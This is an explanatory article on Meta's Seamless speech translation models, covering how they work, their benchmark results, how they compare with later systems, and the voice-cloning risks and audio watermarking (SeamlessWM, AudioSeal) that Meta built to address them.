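# Meta's Seamless speech translation models

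## What the Seamless models are and what they build on

Seamless is a family of translation models from FAIR, Meta's AI research lab. The models handle both speech and text, so a person can talk in one language and get a written or spoken translation in another. Meta released the first model, SeamlessM4T, in August 2023. In November, it released an improved version of SeamlessM4T and three additions to the family: SeamlessExpressive, which keeps the speaker's voice and manner; SeamlessStreaming, which translates while the person is still talking; and a system called Seamless, which does both. Meta published the model files for researchers, with restrictions on use.

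### Why speech lagged behind text

By 2022 Meta had a model that translated text among about 200 languages, but no comparable model existed for speech. *SeamlessM4T* (Barrault, Chung and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the first Seamless model, attributes this mainly to a shortage of audio data and the limits of existing models. A text translator learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing, which are plentiful on the web. A speech translator needs recordings paired with translations, which are much rarer. Even English and Italian, which have more than 128 million matched sentences in text, have only about 2 million pairs of English text and Italian audio. Low-resource languages, which the Seamless papers define as those with under 500 hours of suitable speech, have even less data.

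Most systems also translated in only one direction. Whisper, a speech recogniser that OpenAI trained on 680,000 hours of audio, translates from 96 languages, but only into English. Google's AudioPaLM accepted speech in 113 languages, but its developers reported results only for translation into English. Such a system lets an English speaker understand a Swahili speaker but can't translate the reply into Swahili. Meta therefore reports most of its results separately for translation into and out of English.

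Most speech-to-speech translation, which turns speech in one language into speech in another, also relied on a cascade: a chain of separate systems that transcribe, translate and then speak, each working only on the output of the one before. Suppose an English speaker at a port tells a Spanish listener "The ship leaves at nine", and the speech recogniser transcribes it as "The sheep leaves at nine". The text translator receives only that sentence, which is valid English, so it produces "La oveja sale a las nueve" instead of "El barco sale a las nueve". A speech synthesiser then reads the mistranslation aloud in clear, fluent Spanish, and the listener has no hint that anything went wrong. The original recording could have resolved the error, but only the recogniser had access to it. Any worry in the speaker's voice about missing the boat is also lost at the transcription step.

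Barrault and colleagues point to two further weaknesses. Recognisers transcribe many languages other than English badly, so the chain often fails at the first step. Because developers train the parts separately, the parts may also suit different kinds of language, such as when a recogniser trained on Wikipedia feeds a translator tuned for conversation.

Cascades remained in use because each part can learn from whatever data is plentiful for its task, and developers can swap in a better recogniser or translator as soon as one appears. Translatotron, the first direct speech-to-speech model, came out in 2019 and performed much worse than cascades.

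A direct model translates the source speech without first writing a transcript of it. In the port example, the sound of the vowel and the words "leaves at nine" can both influence the choice of the Spanish noun. The model may still choose the word for sheep, but the choice isn't fixed before translation begins. Researchers define "direct" in different ways. Some reserve it for models that use no text at any stage, others for models that predict the output sound itself. SeamlessM4T fits neither definition when it produces speech, because a single model produces the translated text and then generates speech from it. This avoids the source transcript, but a mistake in the translated text can still carry over into the speech.

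### How to read the scores, and what the parts do

BLEU is the usual automatic score for translated text. It measures overlap with a human reference translation. The calculation finds what share of the output's single words, and of its runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference, takes the geometric mean of those four shares, and marks down output that is too short. The scale runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better. The sheep sentence shows how blunt this is. It shares 4 of its 6 words with the correct Spanish, 3 of 5 pairs, 2 of 4 triples and 1 of 3 runs of four:

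(4/6 × 3/5 × 2/4 × 1/3)^(1/4) ≈ 0.51

That is 51 BLEU points, while the averages in Meta's papers are mostly between 15 and 40. BLEU is meaningful only over many sentences, and even then it doesn't distinguish harmless errors from severe ones.

Meta evaluates spoken output with ASR-BLEU, in which a speech recogniser (Whisper, in Meta's tests) transcribes the translated speech and BLEU is calculated on the transcript. The recogniser's mistakes therefore lower the translator's score, while the quality of the voice barely affects it. *Joint speech and text machine translation for up to 100 languages* (Barrault, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared ASR-BLEU with people's ratings of whether the meaning came through. Across languages, the rank correlation was 0.74 for translation into English but only 0.246 for translation out of it. ASR-BLEU is therefore a poor guide to which languages SeamlessM4T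 speaks well, probably in part because Whisper transcribes some of them badly.

Most of the figures come from FLEURS, a test set of the same sentences read aloud in 102 languages. The shared content makes it easier to compare languages. But prepared sentences read aloud are easier to follow than casual conversation, so FLEURS scores probably overstate how well a system meant for conversation would perform in use.

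Discrete units are numbered codes, one for each 20 milliseconds of speech, that represent what is said and carry little of the voice. To make them, Meta ran recordings through an existing speech model and sorted the resulting snippets into 10,000 clusters. Each unit is the number of a cluster. A three-second sentence becomes 150 numbers, and predicting a string of numbers is much the same task as predicting a string of words. The vocoder turns the units into a sound wave. Prosody is the rhythm, pauses, pitch and loudness of speech. It lets a listener tell "The ship leaves at nine" spoken as a plain fact from the same words spoken as an alarmed question. Unlike SeamlessM4T, SeamlessExpressive is specifically designed to preserve prosody.

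### What Meta already had

Meta's *Introducing SeamlessM4T, a Multimodal AI Model for Speech and Text Translations* (2023) names three earlier projects that SeamlessM4T builds on. One was a direct speech translator for Hokkien, a Chinese language without a widely used writing system. Another, Massively Multilingual Speech, provided speech recognition and synthesis for more than 1,100 languages. The most important was No Language Left Behind (NLLB), whose 2022 model, NLLB-200, translates text among about 200 languages. Wikipedia has adopted NLLB as one of its translation providers.

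The text half of SeamlessM4T is an NLLB model in most respects. The full NLLB-200 has 54.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. Meta chose a smaller NLLB design with 1.3 billion and trained it from scratch on the NLLB training text for the 95 languages it wanted to cover besides English. It added 75 million sentence pairs involving Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. With half as many languages to cover, the small model translated text as well as an NLLB model with 3.3 billion parameters. Meta also rebuilt the vocabulary because NLLB's lacked many common Chinese characters. The new one covers 84% of the 5,000 most frequent characters, up from 54%.

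Meta reused the same NLLB text when it searched web audio for recordings that matched written sentences in other languages. It also used the 3.3-billion-parameter NLLB-200 model to create training examples. Speech recognition datasets contain recordings and transcripts but no translations, so Meta had the model translate the transcripts and used the results alongside human translations. This is an easy way around the data shortage, but SeamlessM4T can learn NLLB's errors.

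### Releases and language coverage

Meta released SeamlessM4T (M4T stands for Massively Multilingual and Multimodal Machine Translation) on 22 August 2023 in two sizes, with 1.2 billion and 2.3 billion parameters. It released the other four models on 30 November 2023: SeamlessM4T v2 (2.3 billion parameters), SeamlessExpressive, SeamlessStreaming and the combined model, Seamless. Meta's *Introducing a suite of AI language translation models that preserve expression* (2023) presented v2 as the base for the other three, and *Seamless* (Barrault, Chung and colleagues, 2023) described all four in detail.

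*Nature* published the peer-reviewed version of the SeamlessM4T work online on 15 January 2025 and in its issue of 16 January. It had received the manuscript on 22 November 2023 and accepted it almost a year later. The article covers both versions of SeamlessM4T. It leaves expressive and live translation to further research, although Meta had built models for both more than a year before the article was published.

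The table shows how many languages each model handles, including English, based on Barrault and colleagues' language lists from November 2023.

| Model | Speech in | Text in | Text out | Speech out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 101 | 96 | 96 | 36 |
| SeamlessStreaming | 101 | none | 96 | 36 |
| SeamlessExpressive | 6 | none | 6 | 6 |
| Seamless (combined) | 101 | none | 96 | 36 |

The figure of "100 languages" in most descriptions of Seamless counts the languages the models accept as speech input. They can produce speech in about a third as many. Counts also differ by one, depending on whether they include English. Meta's *Seamless Communication* model page writes the figures as 100+1, 95+1 and 35+1 and explains that the extra one is English. The *Nature* article gives 36 spoken output languages in its summary and 35 further down.

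Swahili is the only language native to sub-Saharan Africa in which SeamlessM4T can produce speech. It can translate into Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Zulu only as text, and the same is true of Greek, Hebrew, Hungarian and Tamil. It accepts Xhosa, Luxembourgish, Occitan and a few others only as speech input and cannot translate into them. For 13 of the input languages, including Xhosa, Shona and Sindhi, Meta had neither human translations into English nor transcribed speech that it could translate by machine. The model relies largely on what it learned from other languages to translate these 13, so quality varies widely among the supported languages.

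SeamlessExpressive covers far fewer languages. It translates between English and five others (French, German, Italian, Mandarin and Spanish), in both directions.

### Where the models stand in 2026

Meta has kept Seamless available but has not visibly done much more with it. In November 2026, the main page of Meta's *Seamless Communication* still offered the models for download and linked to the SeamlessExpressive demo. In April 2026, SourcePulse's *seamless_communication*, a third-party tracker page, recorded a change to the code within the previous four days. However, it showed only one reported issue and one proposed change in a month, and rated the maintainers' responsiveness "Inactive". Access to SeamlessExpressive seems less reliable. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, one user has asked whether the model can still be downloaded, and another complained that the application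 form was unavailable in some regions.

It is harder to tell whether any Meta product runs on Seamless. The best evidence concerns the automatic dubbing of Reels, the short videos on Instagram and Facebook, which Meta has offered since August 2025. Meta (2025) credits the feature to "Meta AI" and says it imitates the creator's voice in English, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. The link to Seamless comes from a conference talk that the Meta engineer Jordi Cenzano gave in March 2025. According to the notes in ikyle.me's *Instagram Video Translation System Overview Talk by Meta*, the primary model is SeamlessM4T, with other models and tools before and after it. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Dubbing Rollout Ties Into Long-Term AI Language Push* also traces the feature to SeamlessM4T and NLLB. This is plausible because SeamlessM4T can produce speech in all four languages, whereas SeamlessExpressive lacks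 Portuguese and Hindi. SeamlessM4T doesn't copy voices, so if it is the primary model, some other component must imitate the creator's voice.

Meta's *Speaking Our Languages* describes how live translation works on the Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The system transcribes the speech, translates the text and reads out the result with a synthesiser. Meta built SeamlessM4T to replace this kind of three-stage cascade.

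Meta's later language work has mostly aimed to cover more languages. Keren, Kozhevnikov, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Omnilingual ASR*, presented a speech recogniser for more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recogniser had covered before. *Omnilingual MT* (March 2026) expanded text translation to a similar scale, which Slator's *Meta Targets 1,600 Languages in AI Translation* compared with the roughly 200 languages of NLLB. The third project, *Omnilingual SONAR* by Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and Tsiamas, is the closest to Seamless. It represents speech and text from many languages in a common form, and it reached 97% of SeamlessM4T's performance at translating speech into text, though its speech training used only recordings and transcripts, with no translations. All three projects report their translation or recognition results in text. Meta's publication pages also list GSLM2,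 a generative model of spoken language from November 2026, but it is not a translation system.

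## Keeping the speaker's voice and translating in real time

Barrault and colleagues interviewed 34 Mandarin- or Spanish-speaking immigrants to the United States with limited English about what they wanted from speech translation. Twenty had tried a speech translation app. One described handing a phone to a grocery cashier, asking her to speak into it and waiting for the translation while the people around them grew annoyed. All 34 said real-time translation would be especially useful in conversation, and 29 thought natural translation included keeping the speaker's prosody and voice style. One Mandarin speaker worried that a system would miss sarcasm and cause a misunderstanding. The sample is small and covers only two languages, so the proportions may not hold for other users.

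SeamlessM4T starts translating only when the sentence is over, and its rather flat synthetic voice is unrelated to the speaker's own. Meta built SeamlessExpressive to preserve the speaker's voice and SeamlessStreaming to translate while the person is still talking.

### How SeamlessExpressive works

SeamlessM4T v2 generates speech from discrete units that carry little of the speaker's voice. SeamlessExpressive therefore adds an expressivity encoder, a network that condenses the source recording into 512 numbers describing the speaker's voice and manner of speaking. Two components use these numbers to carry that manner into the translated speech.

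Prosody UnitY2, a modified version of the translation part of SeamlessM4T v2, controls speech rate and pauses. It uses the 512 numbers when predicting the units and their durations, and longer units make the speech slower. Its training text included pause labels, so it can mark where a pause belongs in the translation.

PRETSSEL replaces the vocoder and produces the tone and voice style. It uses the units and the 512 numbers to predict pitch and loudness and then a spectrogram, a chart of each frequency's strength over time. A final network converts the spectrogram into a sound wave. If someone says "The ship leaves at nine" quickly and in alarm, Prosody UnitY2 should make the Spanish translation quick, and PRETSSEL should make it sound alarmed, in a voice like the speaker's.

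The encoder learned to isolate manner and voice by helping to rebuild recordings. Meta gave PRETSSEL a recording's units and the encoder's 512 numbers, and trained the two together to reproduce the recording. The units already supply the words, so the encoder has to supply the rest. This training needs no transcripts or translations, so Meta could use more than 61,000 hours of speech in the six languages, though almost three quarters of it was English and only 247 hours were Italian.

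Prosody UnitY2 was harder to train because it needs pairs of recordings that match in both meaning and delivery. Meta assembled about 16,700 hours of source speech. Nearly half came from speech synthesisers reading machine-translated sentences with controlled speeds and pauses. Most of the rest came from matching segments in public audio and multilingual videos, and from real recordings that Meta paired with machine-made English versions. Only 80 hours were commissioned recordings, in which bilingual speakers either acted out sentences in styles such as happy, sad or whispering, or talked freely in pairs over Zoom and then re-enacted the most engaging fragments in their other language. Meta then ran most of the material through a voice converter so that both halves of a pair had the same voice.

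### How well it keeps voice and manner

Meta's main automatic test used mDRAL, its collection of re-enacted conversations. Voice similarity compares numerical descriptions of the original and translated voices, with 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for unrelated voices. AutoPCP, a network Meta trained, predicts how listeners would rate the match in prosody on a scale from 1 to 4. The speech-rate correlation shows whether faster sentences get faster translations. The table gives averages for translation into English from the five other languages.

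| System | Voice similarity | AutoPCP | Speech-rate correlation | Pause match | ASR-BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessM4T v2 | 0.05 | 2.31 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 38.8 |
| SeamlessM4T v2 text + XTTS | 0.33 | 2.78 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 36.7 |
| SeamlessExpressive | 0.28 | 3.19 | 0.64 | 0.39 | 40.2 |

The middle row is a cascade in which XTTS, a publicly available voice-cloning synthesiser, reads out the text translation from SeamlessM4T v2. The cascade matched voices better than SeamlessExpressive but matched prosody less well, and the same was true for translation out of English. When Meta replaced PRETSSEL with a larger generator called Unit Voicebox, voice similarity rose to 0.36, but generating the speech took about six times as long. Meta preferred the faster PRETSSEL, partly because it wanted to use it for live translation.

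These results probably overstate SeamlessExpressive's performance somewhat, because its training data included recordings of the same kind as the test. On FLEURS, which contains neutral speech, it scored lower than SeamlessM4T v2, with 30.5 ASR-BLEU against 32.0 into English and 29.3 against 31.8 out of English. Meta also used AutoPCP to select some of the training pairs, which gives the model an advantage on that measure. AutoPCP is a reasonable but noisy measure. Its correlation with listeners' ratings of individual pairs was 0.49, about the same as one listener's correlation with the others (0.46).

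The human evaluation is a better guide to prosody. Bilingual listeners rated from 1 to 4 how similar the source and translation were in rhythm, emotion and overall expressive intent. On mDRAL, SeamlessExpressive scored 3.65 for rhythm and 3.48 for emotion, against 2.90 and 2.79 for SeamlessM4T v2. The human re-enactments scored 3.82 on both. On the acted recordings, SeamlessExpressive scored higher than the human versions, but different people had performed the two languages, so the human versions matched each other less closely.

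Listeners also rated the speech on its own, from 1 to 5, and SeamlessExpressive scored lower than SeamlessM4T v2. On mDRAL translations into English, its naturalness was 3.70, against 4.32 for SeamlessM4T v2. The largest gap was in sound quality on FLEURS translations out of English, where it scored 2.34 against 4.39. Barrault and colleagues attribute much of this to PRETSSEL, which copies noise and hoarseness from the source along with the voice. The FLEURS result fits this explanation, since listeners gave the original English recordings only 3.65 for sound quality. Meta's claim that SeamlessExpressive is more stable than the XTTS cascade when the source is noisy refers to the accuracy of the words and the match in style and speed, not to how clean the output sounds.

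The evaluation also has large gaps. The prosody ratings cover only translation into English from German, Italian and Spanish, because Meta had no ratings yet for French, Mandarin or translation out of English. The ratings also exclude the XTTS cascade. Meta didn't ask listeners about emphasis or intonation, which an earlier version of the protocol had covered. Most importantly, Meta told listeners to ignore differences between the voices, so the claim that SeamlessExpressive preserves voice style depends only on the automatic similarity score.

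### How SeamlessStreaming chooses when to translate

A live translator must continually choose between writing the next word and listening for longer. In the German sentence "Ich habe das Schiff verpasst" ("I missed the ship"), the English verb depends on the last word, so a system that translates before hearing "verpasst" has to guess. Always waiting for the end of the sentence would avoid the guess, but the translation would no longer be live.

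SeamlessStreaming uses a method called EMMA (Efficient Monotonic Multihead Attention) to decide whether to write or wait for more speech. The text decoder, which writes the translation, has many attention heads, each of which picks out relevant parts of the input. In EMMA, each head also estimates the probability that the model has received enough speech to write the next word or word fragment. The model writes only if the lowest estimate reaches a threshold, normally 0.5. If three heads give 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the model waits because the lowest is below 0.5. If more audio raises the 0.4 to 0.6, it writes the word and repeats the check for the next one. Once it has enough new text, it generates units and speech for that text.

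Training can't simply use these yes-or-no choices, because small changes to the network would usually leave them unchanged and give it nothing to learn from. EMMA works with probabilities instead. Suppose a head's estimates for the first word after one, two and three chunks of audio are 0.2, 0.5 and 1. The probability of writing after each chunk is the estimate for that chunk times the probability of having waited until then:

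- after chunk 1: 0.2
- after chunk 2: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4
- after chunk 3: 0.8 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.4

The expected wait is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2 chunks. The training objective penalises wrong translations, long expected waits and uncertain timing. Without the penalty on waiting, the model could learn to wait until the sentence ended before translating.

Meta built its live translator from SeamlessM4T v2. It kept the speech encoder, the part that processes the incoming audio, unchanged, started the text decoder from the existing one and trained the new timing components. It then adapted the part that converts text into units.

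### What live translation costs

On FLEURS, SeamlessStreaming scored 20.0 BLEU for text translation into English, compared with 23.7 for SeamlessM4T v2, which receives the whole sentence before translating. For translation out of English, the scores were 19.7 and 22.2. Raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.7 improved the score into English by only half a point, so accepting a little more delay doesn't recover much of the loss.

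The average lag of the text was 1.7 seconds into English and 2.0 seconds out of English. This measure counts how much more speech the model needed before each word than an ideal translator that spreads its words evenly over the speaker's sentence. It ignores computing time and can understate the lag when a model produces too many words. In languages for which Meta had no translated speech to train on, the average lag into English was 0.44 seconds, while text quality fell by 31%. A version that corrects for overlong output gives an average of 2.2 seconds into English.

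Meta announced SeamlessStreaming with "around two seconds of latency", which is a fair description of the translated text. The spoken translation finished later, 2.8 seconds after the speaker when translating into English and 4.6 seconds after when translating from English.

Speech also lost more quality than text in most cases, partly because the model generates it in pieces that don't join smoothly. Compared with SeamlessM4T v2, ASR-BLEU for translation into English fell by 16% for languages with plenty of data and by 21% for low-resource languages. For translation out of English, it fell by 20% and 27%. Among languages with plenty of data, Barrault and colleagues found smaller losses and shorter lags for those more similar to English, such as Spanish and German, than for Chinese, Japanese or Hindi.

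### What the combined model gives up

The combined model, Seamless, uses SeamlessStreaming to produce the text and units and PRETSSEL to produce the speech. It leaves out Prosody UnitY2, so it is meant to preserve the overall tone and voice but not the speech rate or the pauses within a sentence. Meta wrote that preliminary user testing hadn't shown this to harm the experience, but gave no details of the tests.

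PRETSSEL also has less of the speaker's audio to use, because it must start speaking before the source sentence is complete. On FLEURS translations into English, voice similarity fell from 0.30 with the full recording to 0.21, and AutoPCP fell from 2.35 to 1.89. ASR-BLEU was 20.4, compared with 22.1 for SeamlessStreaming. The translated speech ended sooner, 2.0 seconds after the speaker instead of 2.8, because PRETSSEL's output was shorter.

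Those figures are for a version whose PRETSSEL covers six output languages. Meta also trained a version that covers all 36, which scored 18.1 into English and 16.2 out of English. SeamlessStreaming scored 21.4 out of English. Meta ran only automatic tests on the combined model, so there are no published listener ratings for it.

### How later systems compare

Newer expressive systems have overtaken SeamlessExpressive. *STEB* (Cheng, Bian and colleagues, 2026) tested six systems on Chinese and English speech from sources such as dramas, audiobooks and news. The table shows the results for five of them when translating from Chinese into English. Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 is a commercial live translator from ByteDance, while UniSS and Step-Audio 2 are models that translate speech directly.

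| System | ASR-BLEU | Emotion match (1–5) | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeamlessExpressive | 17.8 | 3.10 | 0.30 |
| Seed LiveInterpret 2.0 | 26.0 | 3.34 | 0.42 |
| UniSS | 28.6 | 3.61 | 0.41 |
| Step-Audio 2 | 30.8 | 3.57 | 0.48 |
| Three-stage cascade | 38.2 | 1.73 | 0.50 |

SeamlessExpressive came last for translation and voice in both directions. The exact gaps are less certain, because some of the benchmark's creators also developed UniSS. In addition, the reference translations came from a Qwen language model and the cascade translates with another Qwen model, so shared phrasing may have raised the cascade's BLEU score.

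The emotion scores are harder to interpret, because a language model assigned them by comparing written descriptions of the audio, and it agreed only moderately with people. In the listening test in *UniSS* (2025), a three-stage cascade scored 4.48 for emotion, almost level with UniSS at 4.51 and Seed LiveInterpret at 4.56. SeamlessExpressive scored 3.56. The cascades in the two studies may differ, but the results conflict enough that it is unclear whether cascades are bad at preserving emotion. SeamlessExpressive scored below UniSS and Seed LiveInterpret in both studies.

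No system has solved the problem the interviewees described. In Cheng and colleagues' benchmark, the best score for preserving laughter, breathing and similar sounds was 2.31 out of 5. In *PACT*, Song and Nakamura (2026) still describe emotion, rhythm and pauses as weak points of existing systems.

Which system is better for live translation depends on how much delay a listener will accept. In *A Practical Evaluation Method for Long-Form Simultaneous Speech-to-Speech Translation* (2026), Seed LiveInterpret consistently translated better than SeamlessStreaming, but its delay was much longer, by 9.4 seconds in one English-to-Japanese test. *SimulS2ST-Omni* (2026) instead set SeamlessStreaming to a delay comparable to Seed LiveInterpret's. In its small listening study, participants rated the paper's new system well above SeamlessStreaming, even when the new system was set to a shorter delay.

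Hibiki, a live translator from 2025, learns when to speak from training examples that line up the two languages word by word, instead of using a separate threshold like EMMA's. According to *NaturalFlow* (2026), this training leaves Hibiki's speech fragmented, with silences that tire listeners. *X-Dubbing* (2026) applied Meta's speech-rate measure to Hibiki's French-to-English translations and found a correlation of only about 0.3. SeamlessExpressive reached 0.64, but on different recordings and after receiving the whole sentence first. Keeping a speaker's tempo still seems difficult in live translation. Researchers still use Seamless as a reference point, and *DIAL-S2ST* (October 2026) included it among four open systems for comparison.

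Commercial products now also keep the speaker's voice while translating in real time. Google's Gemini 3.5 Live Translate preserves tone, pacing and pitch, according to Tech Times' *Google Gemini Live Translate Keeps Your Voice While Speaking Another Language* (2026). DeepL added voice matching to its live translator in September 2026 and was aiming for a two-second delay with its next model, as CoRRiENTE's *DeepL Voice、話者の声質や感情を保った音声翻訳に対応。遅延2秒を目指す次世代モデルも開発* (2026) reported. In November, DeepL said its new model, Aure v2, had halved the median delay. EconoTimes' *DeepL Launches Aure v2, Says Median Translation Delay Fell 50%* notes that the company published neither the delay in seconds nor its testing method, so nobody can yet compare the new delay with Meta's figures for Seamless.

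Other researchers have also used Meta's measures of expression. In *Benchmarking Speech-to-Speech Translation Models*, Koudounas, Futami and colleagues (2026) included AutoPCP and speech-rate correlation among 46 measures. They then removed measures that largely duplicated one another, dropping AutoPCP but keeping a version of speech-rate correlation in the final set for both directions. They also found that systems differed by more than 30% in naturalness and voice preservation but by only a few points in translation quality.

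## Voice cloning, watermarking and the terms of use

A translator that imitates a speaker's voice can make that person seem to have said something they didn't, sometimes by accident. If SeamlessM4T mistranslates "The ship leaves at nine" into a Spanish sentence about a sheep, the listener hears a stock synthetic voice and may suspect the software. If SeamlessExpressive makes the same mistake, the listener hears a voice like the speaker's own and has more reason to believe the speaker said it.

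People can also misuse a copied voice deliberately. Barrault and colleagues warn of voice phishing, in which a caller impersonates someone to get money or personal information, and of deepfakes, which are realistic fabricated recordings. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) cites a fake recording that urged US voters to stay at home. In May 2025 the FBI warned that impostors were impersonating senior US officials in AI-generated voice messages to get into the recipients' personal accounts. Neither case has a known link to Seamless, but both involve the kind of deception that worried Meta.

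Meta responded with a watermark, a request form for SeamlessExpressive and a licence that restricts its use. Barrault and colleagues described the watermark as only a partial solution and also called for scam prevention, public awareness and industry-wide standards.

### How the watermark works

An audio watermark is an inaudible signal, added to sound, that a matching detector can find. Meta built SeamlessWM to watermark the output of its expressive models.

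An alternative to watermarking is a classifier trained to tell synthetic speech from real speech. Barrault and colleagues tested one that Meta had built for Voicebox, an earlier speech generator. It separated generated speech from original recordings perfectly, but when the real recordings had also passed through a vocoder, its accuracy fell to between 70% and 91%. This suggests that it had partly learned to recognise the vocoder. SeamlessWM scored 100% in the same tests. Its task was easier because the researchers had put a signal in the generated speech for it to find, but a watermark has the advantage that detection doesn't depend on synthetic speech sounding artificial.

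SeamlessWM has two networks: a generator that creates the watermark and a detector that looks for it. Meta trained them together on about 4,500 hours of speech, cut into one-second clips. Each clip contains 16,000 samples, which are single measurements of the sound wave. Training works as follows:

1. The generator receives a clip and produces a faint signal of the same length.
2. For about half the clips, the training program deletes this signal from five random stretches of a tenth of a second each. It then adds what is left to the speech.
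3. The program also edits many of the marked clips, for example by adding noise or an echo.
4. The detector receives the marked and original versions and gives every sample a score from 0 to 1. A score above 0.5 means that it has found the watermark.
5. The program adjusts both networks to make the watermark harder to hear and the detector more accurate.

The localisation loss measures the detector's mistakes at each sample. If the detector's score is p, the penalty is −ln(p) for a marked sample and −ln(1 − p) for an unmarked one. For a marked sample, the penalty is about 0.11 at a score of 0.9 and 2.30 at a score of 0.1. Because the deletions leave some clips only partly marked, the detector has to learn where the watermark starts and stops. This matters when someone inserts a few synthetic words into a real recording, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

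### From SeamlessWM to AudioSeal

AudioSeal appears to be a further development of SeamlessWM. San Roman and colleagues introduced it in January 2024 and presented it at the ICML machine learning conference that July. The three researchers credited with SeamlessWM, Hady Elsahar, Pierre Fernandez and Robin San Roman, are also the first three names on the AudioSeal paper. Both systems use a generator and a detector trained together, networks adapted from Meta's audio compressor EnCodec, and the same amount of speech in one-second clips. San Roman and colleagues also tested AudioSeal on translations from SeamlessExpressive and got results very similar to those on their main test recordings.

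AudioSeal's training is more varied. Besides removing the watermark from parts of a clip, it sometimes replaces those parts with silence or with speech from another recording. It also uses a new loudness loss to hide the watermark.

The loudness loss relies on auditory masking, in which a louder sound makes it hard to hear a faint one at the same frequencies and the same moment. San Roman and colleagues divide the speech and the watermark into short windows and frequency bands, then subtract the loudness of the speech from that of the watermark in each piece. The loss is a weighted sum of these differences, with weights from the softmax function, which strongly favours the largest values.

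Suppose the watermark is 20 decibels quieter than the speech in one piece and 23 decibels quieter in another. The weight of the first piece is

e^(−20) / (e^(−20) + e^(−23)) ≈ 0.95

Training therefore mostly quiets the watermark in the piece where a listener is more likely to notice it, and does little to quiet it further in the other.

AudioSeal's watermark is stronger than SeamlessWM's, but listeners still struggle to hear it. By the two papers' measurements, SeamlessWM's signal has roughly 1/6,000 of the power of the speech and AudioSeal's about 1/400. San Roman and colleagues designed AudioSeal to hide as much watermark power as possible beneath the speech, because they cared about what people hear rather than the raw size of the change.

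AudioSeal can also carry an optional 16-bit message, enough for 65,536 different numbers. A developer could give each version of a model its own number and later trace a clip to the version that produced it, but tracing is much less reliable than detection. With 10,000 possible versions and edited audio, AudioSeal matched 56.4% of clips to the right version. It matched 11.8% of the clips it detected to the wrong one.

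A number in a watermark that identifies a model version could also identify a user. San Roman and colleagues warn that governments could use watermarks to watch dissidents, and companies could use them to find whistleblowers.

### How well it detects marked speech

Both papers compare Meta's watermark, SeamlessWM, with WavMark, a 2023 system that hides a 32-bit message in each second of audio. SeamlessWM detected every marked clip, both unedited and after each of 11 kinds of edit. WavMark detected 99% of unedited clips but missed every clip after one kind of edit. SeamlessWM had an advantage because Meta had trained it on the same kinds of edit.

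San Roman and colleagues ran a harder test, with stronger edits than AudioSeal had met in training.

| Measure | AudioSeal | WavMark |
|---|---|---|
| Average detection accuracy | 96% | 85% |
| Overlap with the marked second | 0.99 | 0.35 |
| Listener rating of sound quality (0–100) | 77.1 | 71.5 |

After one type of filtering, AudioSeal's accuracy was only 61%, well below its average and not far above the 50% expected from guessing, while WavMark still scored 100%. Slashdot's *Meta Has Created a Way To Watermark AI-Generated Speech* (2024) reports Elsahar's figure of 90% to 100% accuracy, which is right for most of the edits but not for this type of filtering.

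The overlap figures come from ten-second clips in which one second carried the watermark. The score divides the time that is both marked and flagged by the time that is either marked or flagged. If a detector flags two seconds that include the marked one, it scores 1/2. AudioSeal scored 0.99, which means the time it flagged matched the marked time almost exactly. WavMark works in one-second blocks, so it can't locate a short insertion nearly as precisely.

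Listeners gave unmarked recordings an average of 80.5, only a few points above recordings watermarked with AudioSeal. The margins of error were 6 to 7 points, so the ratings don't show that AudioSeal sounds better than WavMark.

The difference in speed between AudioSeal and WavMark is much clearer. AudioSeal added its watermark 14 times faster and checked unmarked audio 485 times faster. WavMark's detector has to try 20 starting points in every second of sound, and on unmarked audio all of them fail, whereas AudioSeal scores the whole clip in one pass. Speed on unmarked audio matters most for large-scale checks because most audio on a social network has no watermark.

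### Deliberate removal

San Roman and colleagues tested deliberate attempts to remove AudioSeal's watermark. Attackers who had the detector raised its error rate by around 80% while keeping the sound quality high. Those without it had to damage the audio badly to get a smaller effect. The researchers concluded that the detector's weights, the numbers it learned in training, should stay private.

The AudioSeal paper advises developers to keep watermark detectors private, but Meta published the SeamlessWM detector along with the models and offers AudioSeal's weights for anyone to download. Public detectors let a journalist or a bank check a suspicious recording without asking Meta, but they also give attackers access to the detectors.

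Independent tests have been less favourable than Meta's. Hugging Face's *Watermark Stress Test* lets anyone compare AudioSeal's detection before and after heavy audio compression. Its creators, Patrick O'Reilly and colleagues, reported in 2025 that attackers could remove leading speech watermarks with little loss of quality, even without any knowledge of how the watermark worked. That year, Yizhu Wen and colleagues tested nine audio watermarks, and none survived every distortion. These results suggest that a watermark can label the output of people who cooperate or don't know it is there, but won't reliably expose a determined forger.

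SeamlessExpressive has another weakness because people run it on their own computers. Meta acknowledged that someone could disable the watermarking network by retraining it separately, as with any safety mechanism built from a neural network. Retraining the model for ordinary translation work would leave the watermark intact.

### False alarms and missing watermarks

Even a rare false alarm becomes a problem when most clips have no watermark. Suppose a platform checks 1 million clips, of which 1,000 are watermarked, and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest:

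- unmarked clips: 1,000,000 − 1,000 = 999,000
- false flags: 999,000 × 0.001 = 999
- true flags: at most 1,000

About half of the flagged clips would be false alarms, even if the detector found every watermark. San Roman and colleagues point out that, at the same false-positive rate, a platform that handles 1 billion clips a day would have about 1 million false flags to review. The platform could reduce false alarms by requiring a higher score before flagging a clip, but it would then miss more of the watermarked ones.

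Barrault and colleagues report a false-alarm rate of 0.00 for SeamlessWM. They rounded to two decimal places, so a rate of 0.1% would also appear as 0.00. They measured the rate on 10,000 clips, which is too few to establish the much lower rate that a large platform would need.

The detector is more useful for checking a smaller set of suspicious recordings. If 500 of 1,000 clips carry the watermark, a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce an average of 0.5 false flags and up to 500 correct ones.

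Speech without a watermark may still be synthetic, because the model that produced it may add no watermark or use a different one, or someone may have removed the signal. Watermarked speech isn't necessarily deceptive, since SeamlessExpressive should also watermark honest translations. San Roman and colleagues also warn that attackers could add watermarks to authentic recordings. This could make a real, embarrassing recording look synthetic.

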